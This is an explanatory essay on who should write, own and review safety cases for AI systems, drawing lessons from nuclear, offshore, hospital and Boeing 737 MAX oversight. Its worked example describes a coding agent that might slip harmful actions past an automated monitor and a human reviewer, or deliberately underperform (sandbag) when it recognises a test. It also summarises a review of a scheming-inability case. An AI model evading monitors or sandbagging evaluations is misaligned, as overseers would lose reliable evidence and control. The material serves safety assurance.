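# Who should write an AI safety case, and what honest challenge and review require

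## What a safety case is, and who does what to it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually because a regulator must approve one before it grants a licence. Since 2024, artificial intelligence (AI) companies have begun to write similar documents about their own models. Someone has to write the argument, and ideally someone else looks for its faults before anyone acts on it. AI companies now have to work out who should do each job and what allows writers and reviewers to be frank with one another, which are old questions in aviation, rail, defence and health care.

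### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Many later definitions of a safety case follow wording from the UK Ministry of Defence. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), which compares six British industries, records that in 2007 the Ministry asked for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which concerns the most capable general-purpose systems, divides a safety case into four components: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the argument has to overturn it. Test results and a list of the good practices the developer followed can serve as evidence, but the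 author still has to explain why they show that the system is safe enough.

Engineers often set out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the agent cannot get past the monitor". Evidence is a test result, a record or an analysis. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by specialists in safety engineering and law, cites a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Without an argument, a reader cannot tell why those tests were the right ones to run.

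Suppose a company has built a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself. The company wants to give the agent the same access as its engineers, so that it can read and change internal code and send the changes to live systems. Two checks, an automated monitor and a human code reviewer, are meant to stop any harmful action before it takes effect.

| Part of the case | Content |
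|---|---|
| Top claim | Version 1 of the agent, with an engineer's access to the company's internal systems, will not cause severe harm (any death, or losses above $100 million) in the next six months. |
| Supporting claim: no way through | The agent cannot get a harmful action past the two checks. |
| Evidence | In a copy of the company's systems, testers told the agent to slip harmful actions through. It made 500 attempts and the checks caught all 500. |
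| Supporting claim: no way around | The agent cannot act on live systems without passing the checks. |
| Evidence | An audit of the agent's permissions found no route that avoids them. |
| Defeater | The agent may have recognised the copy as a test and held back. |

A harmful action can take effect only by getting through the checks or going around them, so if the agent can do neither, the top claim follows.

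A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The one in the table challenges the evidence from the 500 attempts, not the logic. It is the suspicion that the agent underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) weighs evidence by asking whether it would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. With E for the evidence and C for the claim, this is the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C). If the agent cannot beat the checks, 500 catches out of 500 are nearly certain. They are also nearly certain if the agent can beat the checks but holds back whenever it suspects a test. The ratio between these two possibilities is close to 1, and another 5,000 attempts of the same sort would not help.

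The company could respond with tests designed to draw out hidden ability, or it could narrow the top claim, for example by giving the agent less access. It could also leave the doubt unresolved, but Barrett and colleagues allow this only where someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the remaining risk. A challenge is a deliberate attempt to show that a safety case fails. A challenger who finds serious defeaters can build them into a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not establish its conclusion.

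Challenge matters because of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes. The people who designed the monitor expected it to work, so when it makes 500 catches they have little reason to ask what else could have produced that result. This can happen even if they are honest and have nothing to gain. The company does stand to gain, since it wants the agent in use, and Barrett and colleagues list conflicted incentives and confirmation bias as separate threats to a developer's argument. The two may need different remedies, because testers whose pay does not depend on the launch date can still see what they expect to see.

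### Author, owner, reviewer and decision-maker

In everyday talk a company "does" a safety case, as if that were one job. There are four.

The author writes the argument and is responsible for its wording. The owner, called the duty holder in regulated industries, is responsible for the risk, in law or in practice, and must keep the case true over time. The reviewer tests the case and did not write it. The decision-maker approves or rejects the release.

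In the coding-agent example, the company is the author, and its safety team drafts the text. The company is also the owner, acting through its head of engineering, who controls the agent's permissions. An outside testing firm is the reviewer. The chief executive decides whether the agent gets its access.

Suppose that in the third month an engineer connects the agent to a new tool and unintentionally opens a route to the live systems that avoids both checks. The claim that there is no way around them is now false. The safety team finished drafting long ago, the testing firm examined the earlier arrangement, and the chief executive approved it on that basis. The owner is responsible for noticing the change and withdrawing the access. Without an active owner, even a carefully written case that was sound at release can soon become wrong. This is why Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety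 case is a document for the whole life of a system, from the start of development to decommissioning.

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer produces a safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and it then goes to whoever must decide. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides, as when a regulator reviews a case and also grants the licence. They also describe a fully internal version, in which a designated team writes the case, a separate team evaluates and approves it, and senior management decides. Everyone involved then works for the same company, so any independence the reviewers have depends on how the company organises its teams. The roles are more separate in the British industries that Sujan and colleagues studied. Manufacturers and operators make the case, independent safety assessors typically examine and challenge it, and a national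 regulator can withhold or withdraw permission to operate.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜 (Bu), describes guidelines for large training runs that OpenAI published in September 2026. A colleague of the case's writer must look for holes in the argument, estimate the risk independently, and write up both in a dissent report. The training team must reply. The case then goes for review and decision to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them.

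### From British industry to AI companies

Britain formally introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In the rest of the energy sector, and in petrochemicals and transport, firms had traditionally shown that something was safe by showing that it followed set design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s undermined that approach, because a firm could obey every rule without examining its system as a whole. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, led Britain to formally require safety cases in its offshore industry. Defence procurement followed in 1996. Under this kind of regulation, the regulator sets a goal and the operator must show that it has met it.

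According to Sujan and colleagues, Cullen thought a safety case should mainly assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic and thorough, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. Critics, including the official inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, have described safety cases that instead became compliance exercises, done to show that a requirement was met whether or not they found or reduced any risk. Buhl and colleagues found little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though they note that most practitioners consider the method effective.

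Safety cases moved to AI in 2024, when Buhl and colleagues and a separate group led by Joshua Clymer each proposed them for frontier systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, started a research programme on them and later published sketches and templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their policies. Feakins and colleagues think something was lost in the move, because AI safety cases mostly try to show after development that tests have found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design, and testing it by firing birds into it is one step among many. By that standard, the coding-agent case above is thin because it doesn't explain how the company trained the agent or why it chose those two checks.

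### The forms now in use

AI companies publish several kinds of safety document that outsiders tend to lump together. The oldest is the company safety framework, a policy covering all of a developer's frontier models. It typically sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what protections each would require. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve examples. A framework can also set out who makes safety decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. These policies change often. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that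 the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework* after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyber capability. Some frameworks are also written with legislation in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, takes its scope from definitions in Californian and European Union law.

A safety case concerns one system in one setting. It can draw on the developer's framework, but Buhl and colleagues warn that showing the developer followed that framework is not enough. Suppose the coding-agent company had a policy that no agent gets staff-level access until the checks catch 99 per cent of test attacks. A safety case would have to report the catch rate and argue that 99 per cent is high enough, given what the missed one per cent could do.

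A risk report is a developer's periodic published assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic made these reports a requirement in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report explains how the models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the protections in place fit together, estimates the overall level of risk, and gives the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify it. A risk report is close to a safety case in function but, unlike a safety case, it can succeed even if it concludes that the risk is uncomfortably high. The same policy comes closer to a traditional safety case when it recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, though Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

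Anthropic writes its own risk reports. It says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in its governance, has been able to request outside review of them and must approve the reviewers. Even so, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

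The documents that AI companies themselves call "safety cases" are more recent, and they now cover work done before release. The 2024 proposals mainly used deployment as their example. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the September guidelines already described, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* shows that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

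### Two recommendations

In each of these forms, the developer writes the safety case. Barrett and colleagues think that is right, with conditions. They examined a case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind had published the case as a research paper with nine authors.

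Barrett and colleagues' first recommendation is that the organisation should be the author. They want a safety case that a company uses to justify deployment to carry the company's name, not the names of employees, because the company takes responsibility for releasing the model. They add that people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism. The recommendation rules out both an outside author and a named individual, although they explicitly argue only against naming an individual.

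The other is that developers should produce safety cases in a no-blame culture, "where challenge and review is accepted as healthy". A no-blame culture usually means one in which people are not punished for the errors or doubts they report. Many safety specialists prefer the term "just culture", meaning one that protects honest error and reporting but not recklessness or deliberate harm.

Barrett and colleagues give each recommendation only a few sentences. Both rest on the judgement of a six-person team that spent three months on a single published case, had limited contact with DeepMind, and did not set out to compare ways of assigning authorship.

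## The argument that the organisation running the risk should write the case

Barrett and colleagues give one reason for the company to write the safety case, which is that it takes responsibility for releasing the model. Regulators and accident inquiries have argued for much longer about who should write safety cases, and their reasons together form a fuller argument with five premises.

1. The organisation knows the system better than any outsider does.
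2. Only the organisation can change the system when the analysis finds a fault.
3. Writing the case teaches the writers what the risks are.
4. Someone has to keep the case current, and an outsider who has finished the job and left cannot.
5. The organisation is responsible for the risk and cannot pass that responsibility to a contractor.

If all five premises hold, the organisation should write its own case rather than buy one. The premise about responsibility is partly a matter of law. The other premises are claims about how organisations behave, so evidence could disprove them.

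### What regulators require

*The safety case in context* (2022), published by Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, explains that the operator of each facility must prepare and submit the safety case, and that "the operator owns the safety case". The regulator accepts or rejects the case, then inspects the facility against it. An operator may bring in specialist consultants, but it should fully understand what they contribute and "drive" the process. It must also document that its workforce participated effectively, because the case has to match how people really work on the facility.

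Several British regimes are similar. In nuclear power, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to belong to the company licensed to run the site, and within that company to the people directly responsible for safety. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, which followed the Grenfell Tower fire, every occupied high-rise residential building in England has a principal accountable person, typically its owner, who must prepare a safety case report on the risks of fire and structural failure. For military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* makes the operator, "who understands the system", responsible for the safety case. The Ministry of Defence both creates and regulates this risk, so it keeps the regulator organisationally separate from the people who prepare the safety case.

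The Military Aviation Authority links Britain's move from set rules to goals with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and explains that regulators could not keep detailed rules up to date as technology changed. The same reasoning applies easily to AI, where techniques change faster than anyone can write rules for them. The choice of author is harder to apply to AI, because for a system in service all of these regimes give the job of writing the case to whoever runs it rather than whoever built it.

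### Knowing the system, and being able to change it

People who work with a system every day know things about it that are not in the drawings. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, a judge who had led the official inquiry into the Nimrod, complained of outside consultants who wrote safety cases for military aircraft they knew little about and might never have visited. Barrett and colleagues had the same difficulty as reviewers, and spent part of their time working out for themselves what Google DeepMind's system consisted of and how it might cause harm. An outside author would have to begin with the same work.

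But an organisation's knowledge is held by particular people, who may not be the ones writing the case, which is why the Australian regulator insists that the workforce take part. AI developers also lack some knowledge that an oil company has. The engineer who designed a shut-off valve can explain why it closes, but an AI developer has to test a trained model to find out what it can do, and the model may perform below its ability in a test. The developer's advantage is that it knows how it trained the model, what access the model has and how the monitoring works. An outsider with the same access to the model could know roughly as much about its behaviour.

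Lord Cullen's principle after Piper Alpha, as the Military Aviation Authority quotes it, was that safety must be organised by "those who are directly affected by the implications of failure". A platform's crew know the equipment and could be killed if it explodes. An AI developer's staff have the same kind of knowledge about their system, but not the same personal stake, because most victims of an AI disaster would probably work elsewhere.

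The organisation running the system also has the power to change it. A consultant who finds that the coding agent has a route around its two checks must persuade someone to close it, while the company's head of engineering can close it that afternoon. NOPSEMA reports that operators often discover gaps in their own arrangements while preparing a safety case and then draw up plans to fix them.

One could reply that an outsider can find the problems too, just as a surveyor can find damp in a house they don't own. The premise shows only that the findings must reach someone with the authority to act, and a consultant can report them to that person. I think the premise is stronger as a claim about timing.

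A consultant usually arrives once the design is settled, and the Military Aviation Authority, citing the safety engineer Tim Kelly, warns that a case produced that late comes too late to influence it. A developer's own staff can start earlier but often don't, as Feakins and colleagues complain.

### Learning by writing

In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London and 31 people died. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, as he had for Piper Alpha, and heard that rail operators relied too often on outside experts to write their safety cases. Haddon-Cave recounts that a Mr Brown, then Assistant Chief Inspector of Railways, told the inquiry that using consultants this way was "completely ineffective". Brown said from personal experience that the process would not work unless people did it in-house and involved all parties. In a report Cullen commissioned, the consultancy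 Entec expected employees who helped produce a case to feel it was theirs and commit more strongly to its arguments. Senior executives told Cullen they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' input was.

This is testimony from experienced people, not a comparison of railways that hired consultants with railways that did not. Brown also set two conditions. An in-house safety case fails the second if a head-office department writes it without talking to drivers and signallers.

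Engineers might learn about their system by writing its safety case. To support the claim that the coding agent cannot get around its checks, for example, an engineer has to list every route by which the agent could reach a live system, and may find one that nobody had thought about. Someone who reads the finished list learns the routes but has not practised finding them, and will be less ready to do so when the system changes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest in *Safety Cases* that safety cases may work partly by prompting engineers to understand their system better, and that automating the process could remove that benefit. If so, a company that had an AI model draft its safety case would lose much of what it gains by having its own engineers write the case instead of a consultant.

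However, the learning goes to whoever writes the case. Barrett and colleagues warn that having a safety case does not ensure that the key people understand the risks, and want reviewers to look for evidence of that understanding. A small safety team could learn a great deal from writing the case while the chief executive who approves the release learns very little. The commitment that Entec hoped for also has a drawback. People who are strongly committed to an argument tend to follow the procedures it depends on, but they are slower to notice that it is wrong.

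### Keeping the case true, and answering for it

Under NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025), an Australian operator may carry out only the activities that its accepted safety case provides for. To do anything else, it must first revise the case, and the regulator normally allows 30 days to assess a revision. New regulations, which NOPSEMA says came into effect in June 2025, also require a revision every five years, even if the operator has revised the case in the meantime.

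Barrett and colleagues note that developers update their models continually between major releases, and that without careful control of these changes, evidence that one version is safe doesn't guarantee that the next is safe. They also raise a problem peculiar to AI. Google DeepMind's case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, such as sufficient awareness of its own situation, but the developer is working to add some of those abilities because they make a product more useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The developer is best placed to watch for that behaviour, and it knows before anyone else when a new version is coming.

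A company could keep a consultant on contract to make the revisions, and authors inside an organisation neglect their cases too. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were left on shelves once written. A case stays current if it has an owner who must update it and who hears about every relevant change. An owner who also wrote the case has a modest further advantage, because it is easier to revise an argument if one remembers why it took the form it did.

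NOPSEMA states that responsibility for preparing the safety case always remains with the operator, though it permits the operator to use consultants. An operator can be responsible for a case that someone else drafts, just as company directors are responsible for accounts that they hire accountants to prepare. But the operator cannot adopt an argument that it doesn't understand. A practical test would be to ask the operator's own staff to defend each step of the case without the consultant present.

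Three of the five premises are mainly reasons for the organisation to own the case: the power to change the system, the need to keep the case current and legal responsibility. The other two, what its staff already know and what they would learn from writing the case, are reasons for them to write it. These two apply only if the people who build and run the system take part.

### Hospital teams as authors

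Safer Clinical Systems, a British hospital programme funded by the Health Foundation charity, put much of this argument into practice. It asked clinical teams to analyse the hazards in one part of their hospital's work, such as prescribing for newly admitted patients, and to write a safety case for it. Eight National Health Service (NHS) sites took part between 2011 and 2014. Five of them, joined by one new site, took part in a second phase that ran until 2016. The teams received training and expert support, though less in the second phase. No regulator required the safety cases, and the teams wrote them for their hospitals' own senior leaders.

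*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the programme. It draws on 143 interviews with team members, programme leaders and senior hospital leaders, and on an analysis of the 13 safety cases the teams produced. One site struggled with the programme and never delivered its case.

The teams did learn about their own systems. Each team identified between 5 and 99 hazards, with a median of 22. One participant described working in a hospital for years and still discovering things that colleagues did. This supports the idea that people learn about a system by writing its safety case, but it also shows how little an insider may know at the start.

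Participants found the work slow and unfamiliar, and they were much better at describing hazards than at arguing that the hazards had been controlled. None of the 13 documents made an unambiguous safety claim backed by a strong argument, and some teams listed what the project had done instead. Liberati and colleagues point out that these methods began in industries where extensively trained engineers design the controls. AI companies employ many engineers, but Barrett and colleagues observe that AI safety evaluation has nothing like the competency requirements that safety-critical industries set for safety roles.

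The teams also lacked power. They could improve communication between staff or settle who was responsible for a task, but they could not fix staffing levels, incompatible computer systems or delays in discharging patients. Often the hospital's board could not fix these either, because the solutions depended on other organisations. One team told its board outright that its processes were unsafe. Others were more resigned. An observer at one meeting noted that staff did not bother to write down some of the changes they wanted, because they knew they could not make them.

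That observation is a problem for the argument that insiders should write safety cases. An author who cannot fix a hazard may leave it out, and readers of the finished case could not tell. Senior leaders also had to choose between spending money on hazards that a safety case predicted and spending it on problems that had already harmed patients.

AI companies have more money than hospitals and control more of the system they are writing about. Still, an AI company's safety team could be in much the same position as the clinicians if another department sets the launch date and the agent's permissions. The team writing the safety case may then be unable to change the system, even if the company can.

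### Maker or operator

An AI developer makes its models and often operates them too. The older industries mostly had the operator write the safety case. After an inquiry into an aircraft whose manufacturer had written its safety case, Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed services and their regulator write cases in-house instead of outsourcing them to industry. Some of the best-known criticism of outsourcing is therefore about a maker writing the case for an operator, and it does not support having AI developers write the whole case for systems that other people run.

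When an AI company uses its own model, it is both maker and operator, and all five premises support having it write the case. Even then, the people who build the model and the people who use it may work in different parts of the company. Google DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", and Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether this meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The researchers who built the model may know little about how a team working on Android or Search would use it.

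The roles separate further when a customer deploys the model. Suppose the company sells its coding agent to a bank. The company knows how it trained the agent and can retrain or withdraw it. The bank decides which systems the agent can reach and who checks its work. Neither knows or controls enough to write the whole case.

Commercial aviation deals with this by dividing the argument. The manufacturer argues for the design, the maintenance organisation for the maintenance and the airline for the operation. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because commercial flying takes place in a clearly defined, stable and well-understood context. Military aircraft do more varied and dangerous work, so the Authority wants a single argument covering the aircraft, the people and the environment. The official responsible for acquiring the aircraft owns the case at first, consults the future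 operator early, and hands it over before the aircraft enters service. If several organisations fly the same type of aircraft for different purposes, each needs its own case, although they can share evidence.

General-purpose AI is more like the military situation, because customers use the same model for many purposes, including some its maker never planned for. This suggests that the bank should write the overall case for its own use of the agent and draw on a case from the maker.

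The NHS in England already has an arrangement of this kind for health software. Under two national standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, the manufacturer writes a clinical safety case for its product, and the hospital or other body that deploys it writes another for its own use. For example, the manufacturer of a tool that drafts a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation can measure how often the tool leaves out a drug allergy. But whether the doctor reads the draft properly before signing it depends on conditions at the hospital, such as how long appointments last and what else the doctor has to do.

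With two authors, each may assume the other has dealt with a hazard. The Military Aviation Authority faces this problem when a contractor test-flies an aircraft after maintenance under one safety case while the normal operator holds another. It wants both cases to set out where the two organisations' work meets and which evidence each takes from the other, and it wants the two to have a reliable way to report weaknesses. For the coding agent, the company would have to tell the bank when a new version behaved differently, and the bank would have to tell the company if the agent found a way past a check. A large bank could probably manage this. A small business would face the shortage of skill that Liberati and colleagues found in hospitals, and might need a template from the maker or a limited set of permitted uses.

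Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is harder still. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model, so the maker can no longer withdraw it or track its uses. The people who run the copies control them but know little about the training, and many will never write a safety case. The maker's last chance to act is before release, and its case would have to cover uses it cannot control, including by people who deliberately remove the safeguards. If the maker cannot argue that the system is safe under those conditions, the starting assumption that it is unsafe still applies.

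The developer should therefore write the safety case for its own decisions to train, use, sell or release a model. A customer who deploys the model makes a separate decision and should write the case for it.

### How good the evidence is

All of this assumes that safety cases are worth writing. Habli and colleagues looked for serious research on whether the money and effort spent on a safety case would do more good if spent on other safety work. They found very little, and judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. The main study of effectiveness relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. They considered reports of large projects that had used safety cases successfully to be "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so the criticism comes from within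 the field.

Safety cases have credible alternatives, such as detailed compliance standards written for a particular industry. Comparing them is difficult because few safety cases are public, companies often can't share data, and senior managers are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice by different methods. Liberati and colleagues spent years on the hospital programme and still had only a limited ability to say whether it made patients safer.

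Habli and colleagues think it very unlikely that something so costly has no effect at all, and they do not conclude that safety cases fail. They want researchers to work out how safety cases affect what engineers do. They propose writing down rival accounts of the steps involved and checking which best fits what happens in real projects.

This approach would suit the question of authorship well. One account is that engineers who write the case discover hazards, change the design and so prevent accidents. A rival account is that they grow attached to their argument and overlook hazards that an outsider would have seen. Researchers could follow some companies that write their own cases and others that hire consultants, and record what the engineers know about the hazards and how many design changes result. The hospital study is the closest to this of the evidence here, but clinical teams wrote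 all 13 of its safety cases, so it cannot show whether consultants would have done worse.

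## The objection that developers would be judging themselves

A company that writes the safety case for its own system is judging its own work. Even honest engineers are subject to confirmation bias. The company also has a conflict of interest because it gains from releasing the system. People there may therefore soften a finding or skip a test even when they suspect something is wrong.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other. Separating the safety team's pay from the launch date does not reduce bias. Training the team to look for faults would help reduce bias, but it would not protect an engineer from a manager's pressure to launch. An outsider could help with both problems, unless they adopt the company's view of the system or need the company's goodwill.

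### Leveson's objection and Wilkinson's reply

The best-known argument about bias comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In her 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she objects that someone who has to argue that a system is safe starts with that conclusion and gathers support for it. Engineers already try to build safe systems and to satisfy themselves that they have succeeded, so another document with the same aim adds little. Leveson thinks safety analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

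An example with invented numbers shows why this could matter. Suppose that before anyone looks, there is a 50 per cent chance that the coding agent has a route around its two checks. If there is one, an analyst gathering support for the safety case would notice it 20 per cent of the time, and an analyst looking for such a route would find it 80 per cent of the time. Neither ever reports a route that isn't there. If the supportive analyst finds nothing, the chance that a route exists falls to 44 per cent. If the analyst looking for a route finds nothing, it falls to 17 per cent. Both might report "we found no route around the checks", and a reader who doesn't know how they searched cannot tell how strong that evidence is.

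People who favour safety cases take this objection seriously. Habli and colleagues call the risk of confirmation bias credible, though they dismiss some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match those of Haddon-Cave, who wanted safety cases to be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

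Peter Wilkinson replied to Leveson in December 2011 in a review, revised in 2014, with the same title as her paper. He was then advising the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, on the Deepwater Horizon blowout. He had also spent ten years regulating North Sea oil platforms after Piper Alpha and had led the design of Australia's offshore safety regulator, so he was defending a system he had helped build. Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem and argues that this is why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He complains that Leveson gives the regulator too little attention.

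He also disputes her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. She gave no source, and he thinks the published North Sea figures don't support her claim. In his view, fixed rules don't avoid the difficulty of proving safety either, because a regulator who sets them is in effect telling firms that they will be safe if they comply.

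Wilkinson's reply moves the burden from the author to the reviewer, so it succeeds only if the regulator has the skill and standing to disagree with the operator. He suspected that American regulators had less of both than their British and Australian counterparts, along with lower status and salaries. His reply also leaves part of Leveson's argument unanswered. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her as suggesting that a safety case leads the regulator into the same mindset as the people who present it. A regulator who begins with the company's account of the agent's two checks may spend the whole review on them and never ask what harm the agent could do without passing through either. The regulator can reduce this risk by listing possible harms before opening the safety case.

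Peter Ladkin responded to Rae by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator. Many of these engineers work for the manufacturers whose designs they approve. In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor reported that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. The contributor saw no systematic bias, which would suggest that any bias does not come from the safety case format. Five years after Ladkin asked his question, the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX led the US Congress to investigate the approval system he had asked about.

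### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. New flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, played a central part in both crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

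The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. It authorises some Boeing employees to check that a design complies with the regulations, and they are meant to represent the FAA's interests while doing so. Unlike assessors in a British safety case regime, they check the design against rules and do not have to be persuaded by an overall argument that the aircraft is safe. The arrangement is still a good test of self-judgement, because Boeing designs the aircraft, argues that it complies, and pays many of the people who assess that argument.

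Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. Some of what it describes looks like confirmation bias. In June 2016 Boeing engineers asked what would happen if the sensor sent wrong data, and whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Their colleagues dismissed these concerns or dealt with them inadequately. Boeing also redesigned MCAS that year to give it more power over the aircraft, but ran several tests only on the earlier version. People who sincerely believed in the design could have made all of these mistakes.

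In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed the employees to whom the FAA had delegated authority, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 people took part. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39 per cent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 per cent of those had experienced it more than once. In their comments they mentioned high workload, the schedule, and the confusion of acting as both the FAA's representative and Boeing's own technical expert.

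Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed instead to the 97 per cent who understood the process for reporting undue pressure when he testified to the committee. Both figures can be true, since an employee may know how to report undue pressure and still feel it. However, the survey measured perceptions, and the published percentages do not show whether pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS.

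Boeing reorganised its delegated unit in 2021 to separate it from the design engineers. Of the Boeing employees the FAA interviewed that summer, 35 per cent raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviación al Día (2021). In 2022 Boeing commissioned Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, to survey just over 1,000 engineers in the unit. As AviationPros reported in *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, 71 per cent replied, and 24 per cent of those surveyed were concerned about retaliation for speaking out. Soltes said that about 20 per cent is typical of large multinational companies. The drop from 39 to 24 per cent does not show progress, because the first figure measured experience of undue pressure and the second measured fear of retaliation.

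A panel of outside experts that Congress ordered in 2020 held more than 250 interviews at six Boeing sites, drew on seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of company documents for its *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly over pay and the ranking that decides who is furloughed. Some members of the delegated unit said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers had behaved differently towards them or they had been given new assignments they hadn't asked for.

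The panel traced some of this fear to how Boeing had divided managers' duties. A manager who decided an employee's salary and promotion might also have to investigate that employee's safety report. A supervisor with power over an engineer's career also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA. Employees would have some reason to hesitate even if these managers were fair-minded. The panel's interviews cannot show how common retaliation was, but an employee who merely expects it may stay silent.

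### Whether the author or the reviewer failed

The 737 MAX could be an argument against letting a manufacturer write the case for its own aircraft or against letting it supply the reviewers, and there is evidence for both. In preliminary findings from March 2020, the House Transportation Committee accused Boeing of concealing crucial information from its customers, pilots and the FAA. Even a good reviewer may not detect facts that an author hides. AirInsight quotes the committee's conclusion that some of Boeing's authorised representatives also failed to pass important information to the FAA.

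Yet the reviewers also failed in ways that had little to do with who wrote the documents. The FAA made its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, three months after the first crash and almost two years after it had certified the aircraft. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the committee's report, quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Four years later, FAA staff told the expert panel about similar cases, in which their managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's own oversight team and Boeing's delegated employees, without consulting either.

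After the crashes, the research organisation Mitre surveyed the FAA's safety staff. Shepardson reported for Reuters that one employee summed up the message from above as "Don't rock the boat with Boeing." Respondents also said that companies complained to senior FAA leaders or to Congress when safety staff got in their way. Only a quarter of the more than 7,000 people who received the survey answered it, according to *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers*, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

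A stronger reviewer would probably have helped more than a different author. An outside firm writing about MCAS would have had to learn about it from Boeing, which had already told the FAA too little. A reviewer with the power to demand documents and the support of its managers could have asked in 2016 what would happen if the sensor failed. Wilkinson's reply to Leveson depends on rigorous challenge from the regulator, which the FAA did not provide. His reply still describes what ought to happen, but even the FAA, one of the world's most experienced safety regulators, could not be relied on to provide that challenge.

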